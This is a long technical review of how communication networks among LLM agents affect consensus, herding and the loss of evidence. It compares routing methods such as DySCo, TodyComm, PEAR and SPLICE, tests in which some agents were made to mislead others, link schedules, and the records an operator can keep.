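Connectivity can affect how fast a group agrees without affecting what it agrees on. Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues (2026), in *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models*, measured both in groups of 20 Gemini 2.0 Flash agents that discussed topics such as bitcoin and veganism for 80 rounds. DeGroot's model predicts that disagreement halves every

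t = ln 2 / (−ln |λ|)

rounds. Here λ is the second-largest eigenvalue of the table of weights that agents give one another, and its size is generally closer to 0 in better-connected groups. If it is 0.9, disagreement halves about every 6.6 rounds, and if it is 0.8, about every 3.1. The agents' actual speed closely matched this formula.

The same model failed to predict where the groups ended up. When Yazici and colleagues sorted final opinions into for, neutral and against, its forecasts were right 32% of the time, no better than guessing. Groups tended to move against bitcoin and in favour of veganism, even when most members started on the other side. This agrees with Dhayalkar's finding about drift. Yazici and colleagues add that the network affects how quickly a group reaches its final opinion. The close match in speed may depend on their prompts, which told agents how much weight to give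 their own opinions. Without those instructions, about twice as much disagreement remained at the end.

The network's shape should also have little effect on a large group's final average. Even if 10,000 agents followed DeGroot's rule exactly, they would end up close to their average starting opinion on any connected network, provided that those opinions were scattered at random and most of the influence was not held by a few agents.

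Some tasks have tipping points, where a small early difference can decide the outcome. In Baumann and Starnini's simulations, agents cannot take back a post once they have shared it. Three of the four posts spread most easily on networks with hubs and least easily on the sparsest network. The fourth needed fewer starting sharers on the sparsest network than on a denser one, because many agents would share it after seeing only one contact share it. In Banerjee and Moghaddas's experiment, too, a forecast near its tipping point reached more agents on a clustered network than on a random one.

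The naming game also has tipping points, but they rarely changed which word won. In 40 of the 42 combinations where groups always agreed, the same word won most runs on every network. One exception was GPT-4o's choice between "she" and "he". In groups of 100,000, "she" won every run when any two agents could meet, but "he" always won when each agent had four neighbours.

The network mattered more when some agents refused to change their word. To overturn an established word on the network with hubs, Passaro and colleagues needed to place such agents in only 3% of positions if they chose the hubs, 16% if they chose positions at random, and 35% if they chose the least connected positions (medians across models and word pairs). An average over random positions, or a measure of the whole network's connectivity, would not show this difference.

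Ilami and Heydari's other games show that the effect of the network can depend on the task, even with the same model and networks. In a game where agents did best individually by contributing little to a shared fund, they copied one another's low contributions. The worst network, two tight groups joined by a narrow bridge, scored 30% below the best. The same four networks made less than 2% difference when agents chose between the safe and the unknown option.

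| Study | What an agent sees | Outcome | Did the network's shape matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dhayalkar | Another agent's credence | Final average credence | Hardly |
| Yazici and colleagues | Neighbours' opinions in text | Speed of agreement | Yes |
| Han and colleagues | Verdicts and reasons, usually with confidence | Accuracy and speed | Yes, though the gains in accuracy are uncertain |
| Passaro and colleagues | Words used in past meetings | Speed, and which word wins | Often for speed, rarely for the word |
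| He and colleagues | Neighbours' choices and payoffs | Average payoff | Slightly, if agents start at random points |
| Ilami and Heydari | Neighbours' choices | Total payoff | Up to 33% in some games, under 2% in the choice between two options |
| Baumann and Starnini | How many contacts have shared | How far a post spreads | Yes |

Model size is unlikely to explain the disagreement. Dhayalkar used models of up to 9 billion parameters, but Ilami and Heydari found clear effects with models of 7 billion. So did Baumann and Starnini, who used a version of Mistral 7B, a model that Dhayalkar also tested. The largest open model in these experiments, gpt-oss-120b, showed one of the smallest effects.

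The content of the messages probably matters more than the network. Dhayalkar's agents exchanged no evidence, so no network could have left any of them uninformed. Han and colleagues' agents exchanged reasons, but they all judged the same claim from the same background text. Among these studies, only the spatial search let agents discover facts that others lacked and pass them on through the network. Shorter network paths helped in that study only once the agents were made to start in different places, which gave them different things to tell one another.

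## How do AI systems decide who reads whom next, and can the rule itself cause herding?

When Wang and colleagues picked each agent's next neighbours at random, the agents did about as well as on a fixed ring. A system can also pick neighbours based on something, such as how often they have answered correctly. Researchers first studied choosing neighbours this way with simulated inquirers and with people.

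### Learning whom to ask

In *Self-Assembling Networks*, Barrett, Skyrms and Mohseni (2017) simulated inquirers who learn by trial and error whom to ask. Each inquirer has a fixed chance, anywhere from 0 to 100%, of finding the truth when it investigates alone. It chooses what to do by drawing a ball from its own urn, which at first holds one ball for investigating and one for each inquirer. If the chosen source yields the truth, the inquirer puts the ball back and adds another of the same kind, making it more likely to use that source again. The inquirers face 200 problems in a row and keep the contents of their urns from one problem to the next.

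By the end, inquirers in groups of five were right 76% of the time and those in groups of twenty 79%, compared with 50% for inquirers who never ask anyone. A group that always followed its best member would have done better still, since the best of five inquirers working alone is right 83% of the time on average, and the best of twenty 95%. In the larger groups, even good inquirers wasted turns on worse sources.

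These figures assume perfect communication. If inquirers sometimes misunderstand one another, success falls to about 64%, and most of the weaker inquirers eventually ask the best one directly, so the network looks like a star. In Golub and Jackson's model, a group with that shape ends up with its central agent's error. The star does less harm here because inquirers learn after every attempt whether the answer worked and can try again if it didn't.

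*The Problem of Intransigently Biased Agents*, by Holman and Bruner, simulates doctors who are not told which of their sources are reliable. As in Zollman's model, they choose between two drugs, but a drug company promotes the worse one and always reports inflated results for it. On a fixed network, the doctors never settle permanently on the better drug. Once they all stop using the worse one, the company's reports are their only new evidence about it, and eventually one of them tries it again.

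In a second version, each doctor adjusts how much it listens to each source. It compares the reported success rate with the rate it expected and calculates t, the difference measured in units of chance variation. The strength of the connection then changes by

Λ × (1.96 − |t|)

where Λ sets the speed. Unsurprising reports strengthen a connection and surprising ones weaken it. Suppose a doctor expects the company's drug to work 50% of the time and the company reports 58%. With 100 patients, t is about 1.6, so the connection still grows, though by less than an honest report would usually add. With 500 patients, t is about 3.6 and the connection shrinks. The company therefore gets away with small exaggerations more easily than with large ones.

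When the true success rates were 51% and 50% and the company added eight percentage points, doctors used the better drug 80% of the time if they could adjust their connections, and almost never if they could not. But some doctors stayed under the company's influence because they had already absorbed its data into their beliefs, so more of it didn't surprise them. O'Connor and Weatherall's distrustful agents also judged sources by their own beliefs, and many of their groups split permanently. The doctors mostly avoided such splits because they kept receiving honest results from their own patients and colleagues.

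### Choosing neighbours with and without feedback

Almaatouq, Noriega Campero and colleagues (2018), in *The Wisdom of the Network*, tested how feedback affects people. In two experiments, about 1,400 participants in groups of 12 did 20 tasks, each time estimating the correlation in a scatter plot. Some participants had clearer plots than others, but nobody knew who, and the researchers reassigned the clearer plots after ten tasks.

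In the first experiment, participants saw how well they and others had done. Those who could choose up to three people to follow made errors 17% smaller than those with fixed, randomly assigned contacts. In the second half of each ten-task period, after they had time to find good sources, their errors were 36% smaller.

In the second experiment, all the networked groups could choose whom to follow, and the researchers varied the feedback. In those later tasks, people who saw only their own scores made errors 21% smaller than people who saw no scores. People who saw everyone's scores made errors 32% smaller than people who saw only their own. Groups without feedback did not improve from task to task. No group had both fixed contacts and no feedback, so the experiment can't show whether choosing whom to follow helps without feedback.

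Letting agents choose whom to follow might help a little even without feedback, because accurate people still attracted more followers. Almaatouq and colleagues suggest that people used their own confidence in place of the missing scores. Someone who is rightly sure of an answer can infer that a neighbour who disagrees is wrong, and stop following that neighbour. This works only if confident people are usually right, as they were in these experiments.

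Other studies also suggest that people use feedback when it is available. In *Individual and collective learning in groups facing danger*, participants who could form a link with someone did so 78% of the time if that person had acted correctly in the last round, and 51% of the time otherwise. True warnings then spread better. But a group can be too strict about past results. The simulated agents in *Emergence of opinion leaders in reference networks* drop sources that perform below a threshold, and the higher the threshold, the worse the group does in the long run.

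Most groups of AI agents get less feedback than any of these, because they discuss one question for a few rounds and finish before anyone reveals the answer. A system that chooses their links must either learn in advance what reliable agents look like or go by signs such as confidence. If choosing neighbours helps only when agents learn who was right, a system that relies on such signs should do no better than one that links agents at random.

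### DySCo scores every possible link

Only about a tenth of the designs that Motger and colleagues surveyed change the links between agents during a debate. Some keep the same agents and rewire the links between them, while others add and remove agents or let a human user do so. The survey found hardly any principled rules for when and how the links should change.

Gou and Liu (2026), in *Dynamic Trust-Aware Sparse Communication Topology for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Consensus*, describe one such system, DySCo. Each agent first answers alone and reports its confidence. The system then gives a score to every link through which one agent could read another. With the default weights, the score is

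0.30 × T + 0.20 × C + 0.25 × D + 0.15 × H − 0.10 × L

T is the sender's trust score, and C is its confidence. On a multiple-choice question, D is 1 if the two agents' answers differ and 0 if they match. H measures how relevant the sender's role is to the reader, and L is the cost of the message. Each agent reads the two senders with the highest scores.

A sender writes each reader a critique of at most 120 words, giving the sender's answer, its most important reason and at most one possible error in the reader's reasoning. The reader also sees each sender's trust score and is instructed to treat what a low-trust agent writes as an objection to check, not as direct evidence. The reader then keeps or revises its own answer.

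All agents start with the same trust score, which the system updates after each exchange:

new T = λ × old T + (1 − λ) × (ρ × V + (1 − ρ) × M)

V is a verifier's rating of the agent's reasoning, and M is the agent's agreement with the current majority. The setting λ determines how slowly trust changes, and ρ divides the remaining weight between V and M. When the discussion ends, each agent's vote counts in proportion to its trust score times its confidence.

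The M term can cause herding because it raises an agent's trust score for siding with the majority, whether or not the majority is right. Gou and Liu also warn that agents who do well early can gain readers and trust while others drop out of the discussion.

In tests with six agents running on GPT-3.5 Turbo, DySCo averaged 82.7% accuracy on sets of questions covering mathematics, logic and common sense, with 300 questions from each set. Average accuracy was 80.8% when every agent read every other, 78.9% with two random neighbours and 78.8% on a ring. A vote on six independent answers reached 77.0%. DySCo's lead over the fully connected group is only about six questions per 300, but it also used about 70% fewer tokens, the pieces of text that models read and write.

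On the mathematics questions, accuracy fell from 84.3% to 81.5% without trust scores and to 82.1% without the disagreement term. These results don't show whether choosing neighbours helps when agents get no feedback, because the verifier may provide feedback. In Gou and Liu's system, the verifier can be a program that checks mathematical answers or tests code, or another language model where no such program exists.

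They also measured disagreement among the agents as consensus entropy, which is zero when all agree. On the logic questions, it fell from 1.54 to 0.25, but 21.5% of the final answers were still wrong. Because 0.25 is an average, the groups that answered wrongly may have been unanimous or still divided. DySCo ends a discussion once entropy is low enough, so a group that quickly agrees on a wrong answer gets no further chance to correct it.

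### TodyComm learns from final answers

TodyComm, Fan and colleagues' system, learns from right answers, but only during training. In each round, a small neural network processes what each agent wrote, what its neighbours wrote and how the two differ. It gives each agent a number between 0 and 1, called the agent's potential. The value of a link is the product of the potentials of the two agents it connects.

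The system excludes agents with very low potentials and adds links in order of value. It skips any link that would exceed an agent's limit or close a loop. Agents answer one after another within a round, so a loop would leave some of them waiting for each other. In training, the system adjusts the network to favour graphs that led the group to a correct final answer.

Multiplying two agents' potentials to score a link makes an agent with little to offer less likely to receive information, although that agent may need it most. If three agents have potentials of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, a link between the first two scores 0.72, but a link from the first to the third scores only 0.27.

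Fan and colleagues tested six agents running on GPT-4.1 nano over four rounds. Two, three or four of them began arguing for a wrong answer in round 3 or 4. A single misleading message was enough to lower a reliable agent's accuracy by 22% to 61%, depending on the question set. The baselines were random and complete graphs and two methods that optimise the graph beforehand, G-Designer and AgentPrune. The table shows TodyComm's accuracy on three of the five question sets, with the best baseline in brackets:

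| Question set | 2 misleading agents | 3 misleading agents | 4 misleading agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 72.1% (69.3%) | 68.9% (55.3%) | 64.7% (53.4%) |
| OpenBookQA (science) | 84.8% (73.8%) | 84.2% (44.2%) | 80.5% (41.0%) |
| MedQA (medicine) | 61.0% (67.0%) | 60.2% (48.5%) | 57.5% (45.7%) |

TodyComm's advantage is largest when at least half of the agents mislead the others. When only two did, it lost to simpler methods on the medical questions. Some of the advantage may come from choosing whose answers count in the final decision, rather than from choosing who reads whom, since the baselines count everyone's answers.

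When Fan and colleagues told the system which agents were reliable instead of letting it learn this, accuracy with four misleading agents was only 49.7%. This is weak evidence that knowing whom to trust is not enough, because their explanation doesn't account for the low accuracy. They explain that the two remaining agents are both right on the same question about half the time, and that the system picks an answer at random when they disagree. But they put a single agent's accuracy at 70.6%, and picking at random between two such agents is also right 70.6% of the time, so something else must have lowered the result.

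### PEAR sends confident dissent to unsure agents

Feng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *PEAR*, offer a cleaner test, because their system never learns which agents were right. Each of five agents answers alone and rates its confidence from 1 to 5. In every round, PEAR considers many ways of placing the agents in a fixed pattern where each reads two others, and scores them by

0.4 × T − 0.7 × I − 0.7 × L

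T is the share of links that run from an agent with a confidence of 4 or 5 to an agent with a different answer and a confidence of 3 or less. The penalty I grows when many links start from agents whose earlier critiques others accepted, and L grows when links start from agents with a confidence of 1 or 2. PEAR then picks an arrangement at random, with higher-scoring arrangements more likely to be picked.

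In Barrett and colleagues' model, an agent gains readers when it succeeds, whereas in PEAR an agent loses readers when it persuades others, whether or not it was right. PEAR's penalty limits how far one agent can mislead the group, but it also reduces the reach of an agent that is consistently right.

Feng and colleagues tested PEAR on four sets of questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions and mathematics, using six models that included GPT-5.4 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5. In the table, accuracy is the average of all 24 combinations of model and question set, and the other rows cover the four open models:

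| | Everyone reads everyone | Two random neighbours | PEAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 69.0% | 69.0% | 74.8% |
| Chance that a wrong agent becomes right in a round | 32.6% | 31.8% | 33.9% |
| Chance that a right agent becomes wrong in a round | 11.8% | 11.5% | 9.6% |
| Links between agents with different answers | 44.8% | 49.8% | 67.6% |

The accuracy figures are averages of the individual results. Feng and colleagues state averages of 70.1% for PEAR and 62.0% for the fully connected group, which don't match those results. PEAR's lead also shrank when they ran two of the models on the complete versions of two question sets, where it beat the best fixed graph by only 0.8 to 3.9 percentage points.

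Still, PEAR beat random neighbours without any feedback about who was right. Most of the gain came from agents abandoning fewer right answers. If the rates in the table stayed constant, accuracy would level off at about 78% with PEAR and 73% with random neighbours. PEAR probably helped because confident agents were right more often than unsure ones, which is the explanation Almaatouq and colleagues gave for people. Wang and colleagues also tested links guided by the agents' uncertainty, but they conclude that random links to distinct peers are more cost-efficient.

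The closest measure of herding in the three systems' tests is the rate at which agents switch from a right answer to a wrong one, but this rate includes agents that would have switched without reading anyone. None of the three papers reports how often a whole group agreed on a wrong answer. They also don't count uninformed agents, and would have found few, if any, because every agent saw the whole question.

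### Removing links or agents

Other systems start with many links and remove those predicted to be unnecessary. AGP, the system Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) present in *Adaptive Graph Pruning for Multi-Agent Communication*, combines soft pruning, which lowers the weight of a link, if necessary to zero, with hard pruning, which removes an agent from the task. They tried out many teams on each kind of task, kept the best two graphs for each, and trained a neural network on 460 examples. The neural network predicts which agents and links to keep from the question and the agents' roles. In their illustration, it keeps the "Math Solver" for a mathematics question and drops the "Insect Researcher".

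The AGP paper compares AGP with single agents, voting and several fixed graphs on six sets of questions about general knowledge, mathematics and programming. It reports average improvements of 2.6% to 9.8%. The evaluation covers accuracy and cost, but not whether the groups agreed on wrong answers or missed evidence.

AGP sets the graph for each task before the agents start, and the graph then stays fixed. Other pruning methods are harder to classify. Motger and colleagues count AgentDropout, which removes both agents and links, among the designs with changing links. Fan and colleagues classify it as fixed during use because it removes them during training. The share of systems with changing graphs therefore depends partly on how "changing" is defined.

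Losing a link is usually less serious than losing an agent. If a system cuts the link from F to E in the outage, the log entry may still reach E through another agent, but the group loses the entry if the system removes F before any agent has read it. A method like AGP would have to decide whether to keep F before F opened its log, and a report about a faulty software release gives little reason to keep an agent that manages certificates.

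### Two ways to route the same five agents

An invented example shows how the choice of links can decide the outcome. Agents A, B and C wrongly blame a new release for an outage, each with a confidence of 0.9. D and E correctly blame an expired certificate, each with a confidence of only 0.4. Both found the expiry in a log but are unsure whether it caused the outage. Each agent may read two others.

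If the system routes by confidence, everyone reads two of A, B and C, and nobody reads D or E. If it routes by disagreement, A, B and C read D and E, while D and E each read two of A, B and C. The result after one exchange also depends on how the agents revise their answers:

| How agents revise | Routing by confidence | Routing by disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the majority of their own answer and the two they read | All five blame the release | A, B and C blame the certificate, D and E the release |
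| Follow the side with the higher total confidence | All five blame the release | All five blame the release |
| Accept the log entry if they have it or can read it | A, B and C blame the release, D and E the certificate | All five blame the certificate |

Routing by confidence produces a wrong majority in every row. In the first two rows, D and E herd by giving up an answer that their own logs supported, and the group reaches a wrong consensus. In the third, D and E keep their answer, but A, B and C stay uninformed and outvote them.

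Routing by disagreement can lead agents to the right answer but doesn't guarantee it. In the first row, the two camps swap answers, then swap back after a second exchange, so a final vote is right after one exchange and wrong after two. In the second row, A, B and C each weigh their own 0.9 against a combined 0.8 from D and E, and keep their answer. The agents all end up right only when they look at the evidence.

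PEAR would favour the same direction of influence as routing by confidence. On its scale, A, B and C might report 5 and D and E might report 2. PEAR would then reward links from the wrong agents to the right ones and penalise the reverse. Its penalty for past influence could not help in the first exchange, because no agent would have influenced another yet.

DySCo would favor links between agents who disagree. Suppose relevance and cost are equal and all five trust scores start at 0.2. For agent A, a link to D scores 0.39 and a link to B only 0.24, because the 0.25 for disagreement outweighs B's greater confidence. But DySCo then assigns less trust to D and E, the agents who are right. If λ and ρ are both 0.5, the verifier rates everyone at 0.5, and nobody changes their answer, then after one exchange A, B and C have trust scores of 0.475, and D and E have 0.225.

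A, B and C would still read messages from D and E in the next round, but those messages would carry a lower trust score. In a final vote weighted by trust and confidence, D and E would have 12% of the weight, although they make up 40% of the group. At this setting, even a perfect verifier that gave D and E a 1 and the others a 0 would only make all five trust scores equal.

The example assumes that the wrong agents are the confident ones, but PEAR's results suggest this was not usually so in its tests. PEAR beat random neighbours by six percentage points on average even on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, where one might expect models to be confidently wrong. Confident agents may still have talked the others out of a right answer on some questions, which an average would not show.

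Routing that concentrates influence on a few agents is not always harmful. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people and found that whether a centralised network made a group more accurate depended on how its members' first estimates were distributed.

### How an agent ends up uninformed

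In the routing example, A, B and C miss the log entry because the system never links them to anyone who has it. Pruning also makes an agent miss the entry if the removed link was the only way for it to reach that agent in time.

An agent can also miss information by joining too late. Some of the systems that Motger and colleagues describe form a new team for each part of a task or activate agents that were inactive. Suppose such a system adds an agent to the outage team in round 3, and the agent reads everyone's answers from round 2. If F quoted its log entry only in round 1 and no other agent repeated it, the new agent won't see the entry, even though it has a link to every other agent. An agent that was present from the start will also miss the entry if it has no time-respecting path from F.

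Evidence may reach an agent and then disappear from its prompt. In 94.7% of the designs in the survey, agents can draw on the messages of the current debate, which the system typically adds to the prompt in sequence. Because a model can take in only a limited amount of text, some systems compress older messages. An agent might then read the log entry in round 2 but no longer have it when it answers in round 5. Its last answer then suffers as an uninformed agent's would, although the agent isn't strictly uninformed, because it did receive the entry. The program that sets a narrow attention width withholds messages before the agent has read them.

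A summary can keep a conclusion but leave out the evidence for it. In 10.6% of designs, agents pass on shortened messages, and Motger and colleagues warn that these may omit critical details. In some designs the judge sees only a summary of the debate, so the agent that makes the final decision may be uninformed.

DySCo's short critiques carry the same risk, though Gou and Liu's tests could not reveal it. When they removed the compression, accuracy on the mathematics questions rose only from 84.3% to 84.5%, while token use rose by 82%. But every agent already had the full problem, so a short message could not deprive it of any facts. Compression might reduce accuracy much more if one agent had a log that the others could not open.

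A list of who reads whom doesn't show whether text was missing from a prompt or evidence was left out of a summary. To find these gaps, a developer also needs a record of what each agent received.

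## What reduces herding and keeps agents informed when the network changes?

Developers can reduce herding by limiting how much agents read from one another, or keep agents better informed by letting them read more, but each measure can make the other problem worse. Most tests of these remedies used fixed networks, so how well they work on changing networks is largely inferred.

### Discounting agents that everyone reads

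If most of a group listens to one agent, that agent's mistakes reach everybody. Liu and colleagues propose a rule that gives each agent a price, which starts at 1. The system divides an agent's usual weight with every reader by this price, then rescales the weights so that each reader's attention adds up to 1. After each round, it updates the prices:

new price = old price × total attention the agent received

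An agent that received more than 1 in total therefore gets a smaller share in the next round, and an agent that received less than 1 gets a larger share.

Suppose four agents each divide their attention among all four, themselves included, and all of them rank agent H far above the rest:

| | H | Each of the other three |
|---|---|---|
| Share of every reader's attention | 97% | 1% |
| Total attention received | 3.88 | 0.04 |
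| New price | 3.88 | 0.04 |
| Share in the next round | 25% | 25% |

One update is enough here because all four agents have the same ranking. When rankings differ, it takes several.

Liu and colleagues' program withholds messages that get little attention, so each of the four agents would at first see only H's message and, after the update, all four messages. The rule therefore also gives agents evidence they were missing, and the experiments do not separate this benefit from the reduction in herding.

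Liu and colleagues tested the rule with narrow attention and a wrong agent at the hub. With one price update per round, accuracy rose from 10% to 61% on HiddenBench with 24 agents, and from 5% to 18% on Werewolf with 16 agents. They attribute the weaker Werewolf result to too few rounds. But villagers with narrow attention were right only 16% of the time when the rule was off and the werewolf made no false accusation. The rule therefore did about as well as removing the accusation, and most of the remaining errors probably came from prompts that contained too few alibis.

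Widening attention worked better than the rule in both tasks. Without the rule, groups of the same sizes reached 77% on HiddenBench and 59% on Werewolf when agents could read nearly everyone. The rule is most useful when long prompts are too expensive. When attention is already wide, it can reduce accuracy, which fell from 73% to 60% in HiddenBench groups of eight and from 87% to 48% in Werewolf groups of six. Developers would do better to apply the rule only when a few agents get most of the attention.

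A more basic objection is that the rule penalizes popular agents whether or not they are right. If everyone reads F because F has the log entry, the rule makes F harder to hear in the next round. Suppose F is one of six agents with independent errors, and the variance of F's error is a fifth of that of each other agent. The most accurate weighted average gives F half the weight and each of the others a tenth. Equal weights would raise the effective sample size from 3.3 to 6, but they would also raise the variance of the group's error by 44%.

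Liu and colleagues describe a version of the rule that aims for such unequal weights, but it requires knowing beforehand how accurate each agent is. They also show that a capable central agent can be useful. In a task where 16 agents each had to choose a colour different from their neighbours', groups with two stronger agents at the hubs ended with 9.3 conflicts on average, compared with 15.1 when the stronger agents were at the edge.

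The tests kept the communication graph fixed, but the messages that reached each agent changed each round with the prices. Of the remedies for herding, this one has therefore been tested under the conditions closest to a changing graph.

### Letting some agents answer first

Lu, Chong and colleagues (2024), in *Enabling Asymptotic Truth Learning in a Social Network*, study who should choose first when agents see only their neighbours' earlier choices. A random order fails on sparse graphs because a fixed share of agents choose before any of their neighbours and have only their own evidence. On a complete graph, where each agent sees every earlier choice as in the cascade model, no order rules out a wrong cascade.

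A better order relies on one agent, the collector, that has many neighbours who are not linked to one another. Those neighbours choose first, each using only its own evidence. The collector then combines their choices with its own evidence, and the other agents choose in an order that spreads its answer outwards. Lu and colleagues prove that almost every agent in a very large group ends up right under this order. The number of neighbours who choose first must keep growing as the group grows, but their share of the group must shrink towards zero. Nearly all the other agents must also have a path to the collector that does not pass through those neighbours.

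Suppose 100 agents each have a log that is right two times in three. If 20 of them answer alone, the collector can use 21 logs, including its own, and is right 94% of the time. If the remaining 79 follow the collector, the group's average accuracy is 89%, compared with about 80% when all 100 choose in turn and see every earlier choice. In a group of six, having four answer alone instead of in turn raises the accuracy of the last two only from 77% to 79%, and it lowers the group's average from 73% to 71%.

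Agents can also answer in stages when none of them can read more than two others. With seven agents, four answer alone, two more each read a different pair of those four, and the last reads those two. The first four are right 67% of the time. If each later agent follows the majority of its own log and the two answers it reads, accuracy rises to 74% for the next two and 80% for the last. An agent with all seven logs would be right 83% of the time.

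In most groups of AI agents, each agent already answers alone in round 1. The theory from Lu and colleagues suggests that a few agents should then collect those answers before spreading them to the rest. A system with a changing graph could do this by opening links to those few agents first, and links from them to the others afterward. But Lu and colleagues studied fixed graphs and agents that choose only once, and none were AI agents.

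Their proof for the collector also assumes that agents know whose answer deserves the most weight and that they make independent errors, but copies of one model often share errors. Neighbours who answer early and know little can also mislead an agent that just follows the majority. Even so, a tailored order did better than a random one in Lu and colleagues' simulations of agents who follow the majority.

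Giving individual agents better evidence can also prevent a cascade. *Steering the Herd* (Arghal, He and colleagues, 2025) models a planner who pays to make each agent's private signal more accurate. An agent ignores its signal when earlier choices give it a credence in the answer they favour that is higher than the signal's accuracy. In the cascade example, that credence is 0.8 after A and B both say "release", so a log that is right 67% of the time cannot change the next agent's answer. If a log that is right 85% of the time points to the certificate, the agent's credence in the release falls to 0.41 and its answer changes.

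The planner's power is also a risk, because Arghal and colleagues show that a planner who wants a particular answer will sometimes accept a penalty to make signals less clear. Their model lets every agent see all earlier choices, so it doesn't cover changes in who reads whom.

### Adding one missing link

Some agents give a wrong answer because nobody sent them a fact that the group already had. *Locating and Closing Information Gaps in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gong, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of agents planning a trip abroad. One agent finds a flight that stops in a third country, but the agent that checks visa rules never hears about the stop, so the itinerary omits a transit visa.

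Their method, SPLICE, starts after a fixed group of agents has produced an answer. It predicts which answers are poor and picks the missing link most likely to change each one. The agent at the start of that link writes a message about what the receiver seems to lack. The receiver and all agents that depend on it then answer again. Finally, a trained model compares the two runs and estimates the chances that the new answer is better or worse. SPLICE adopts the new answer only if

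chance of improvement × (1 − predicted score) > chance of harm × predicted score

where the predicted score is its estimate of how good the original answer was, from 0 to 1. Suppose the chance of improvement is 30% and the chance of harm is 10%. SPLICE adopts the new answer if the predicted score is 0.4, but keeps the original if it is 0.8, because there is more to lose.

On ToolBench, a set of tasks that require calls to web services, the average score rose from 0.635 to 0.686 and the cost rose by 44%. On four sets of reasoning and planning tasks, the score rose from 0.665 to 0.703 and the cost by 25%. When Gong and colleagues reran the same agents on ToolBench without any new message, the score reached 0.667, so over 60% of the gain there came from having a second attempt to choose from rather than from the new link.

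Only 613 of 28,560 trial links delivered a fact that the receiver lacked and then used. In about half of those cases, no other path connected the two agents. In the rest, another path existed, but agents along it had rewritten the message until the fact was gone.

SPLICE changes the graph between two runs of the same task, and Gong and colleagues did not test it on links that change while agents are deliberating. A developer could run a similar check between rounds, but every trial would delay the discussion.

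### Sending evidence with its origin

An agent could quote the evidence itself, such as a log line, and say who found it and when, rather than pass on only a conclusion. This would address both herding and uninformed agents. The evidence would be less likely to get lost as agents rewrite each other's messages, and a reader could recognise evidence it had already counted, which the naive agents in Dasaratha and He's model cannot do.

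Forwarding more text makes prompts longer, and forwarding everything is not the best use of the space. In Gong and colleagues' tests, passing on the sender's whole answer scored 0.673, compared with 0.686 for a message written to supply what the receiver lacked. A short quotation labelled with its origin may combine the benefits of both, but the tests did not compare messages with and without such labels. Labels would matter most on a changing network, where the same log line can reach an agent from different neighbours in different rounds.

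### Scheduling links before the vote

With the same number of links in a different arrangement, all six agents in the outage would have received F's log entry:

| Round | Agents that read each other |
|---|---|
| 2 | A and B, C and D, E and F |
| 3 | A and C, B and E, D and F |
| 4 | A and E, B and D, C and F |

F's entry reaches E in round 2, B and D in round 3, and A and C in round 4. Every agent has a time-respecting path to every other agent before the vote. The developer can draw up this schedule without knowing who holds the important evidence. It takes three rounds of reading, the minimum for six agents who each read one other agent per round.

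The schedule works only if agents repeat what they have read. Mazumder, Roy Dipta and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents do this in *AgentCollabBench*. They gave one agent a unique label, such as the name of a data source, and checked which later answers still contained it. GPT 4.1 mini dropped the label at 16% of steps when agents formed a simple chain and at 33% of steps on graphs where separate branches merge. The other three models also dropped it more often on merging graphs, at rates from 16% to 65%.

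Under the schedule above, D's evidence reaches E only through C and then A. If each of them drops it 16% of the time, E receives it in 71% of cases. At a 33% drop rate, E receives it in only 45%. A developer who cannot rely on agents to repeat evidence needs more direct links or a shared record that all agents can read.

The losses on merging graphs are also a problem for the collector in Lu and colleagues' order. In 47 of the 90 cases in which a label did not make it through a merging graph, the merging agent received the label in at least one message but left it out of its answer. In one case, three agents reported to a fourth, and only one of them mentioned that the company had to keep raw data for 97 days. The fourth agent wrote a complete plan without that requirement. So an agent may be good at counting votes and still lose a fact that only one other agent mentions.

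### When more contact makes things worse

A wrong diagnosis can spread along the same paths as F's log entry and reach just as far. This happened in the second version of the outage, where every agent read all the others.

Gong and colleagues' results show this conflict. The original groups completely answered 91 of 230 ToolBench requests. Adding every missing link at once raised the average score slightly, from 0.635 to 0.651, but reduced the number of complete answers to 79. The extra messages supplied some missing facts but also led agents to replace answers that were already complete. SPLICE, which added one link at a time and could reject the result, produced 103 complete answers.

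Mazumder and colleagues found less sign of a conflict. With GPT 4.1 mini, almost all labels survived when every agent could read every other, compared with about half on merging graphs. They also planted a false statement with one agent and counted how many later responses relied on it. The share ranged from 18% to 40% depending on the model, but the type of graph significantly affected it for only one of the four models, Llama 3.1 8B. More contact therefore preserved information without clearly spreading the falsehood. But they wrote each task for a particular graph, so the groups they compared did different tasks. One agent with a false belief also puts less pressure on the others than a wrong majority does.

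### Separation first, contact later

One compromise is to let agents work apart and connect them later. The outage schedule partly does this. When A and C read each other in round 3, A has heard only from B, and C has heard only from D. If they agree, two separate pairs of logs support their answer. In round 4, A and E both have evidence from A and B, so their agreement partly reflects the same evidence. With eight agents, a developer can avoid this overlap by linking pairs in round 2, joining the pairs into groups of four in round 3, and joining those groups in round 4.

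The longer agents work separately, the less time they have to share evidence. If twenty agents each read one other agent per round, they need at least five rounds for everyone to receive all the evidence, so in a six-round task they can work alone only in round 1. If they can all read one another in the last round, they can work alone until then, but each must process 19 messages at once.

Keeping agents apart for a long time is worthwhile mainly when they keep finding new evidence, as they do in Zollman's simulations. Agents that receive nothing new after round 1 can only reconsider what they already have, though this was enough to shift the credences of Dhayalkar's small models. Agents that have worked apart for several rounds may also be harder to correct, since Gemma was less likely to change its answer when it could see its earlier responses.

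For a short task, the most plausible plan is for agents to answer independently for one round, then exchange quoted evidence on a planned schedule, and give verdicts only at the end. Support for this plan comes from theory and from experiments with fixed graphs. The plan would also not correct an error that all agents share from the start.

### What an operator can measure

An operator who changes the graph needs to know which failure became more or less common. The final answers are not enough, but most of the necessary records are easy to keep:

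| Record | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Each agent's answer before it reads any other | Errors the agents already shared |
| The full text of every prompt, by round | Who received which evidence, and when |
| How much attention each agent receives | Dependence on a few agents |
| Where a planted label disappears | Agents or links that lose evidence |
| How many answers repeat a planted false statement | Copying that a shared error is unlikely to explain |
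| What new content in a changed answer came from a message | Whether the agent learned something or only switched sides |

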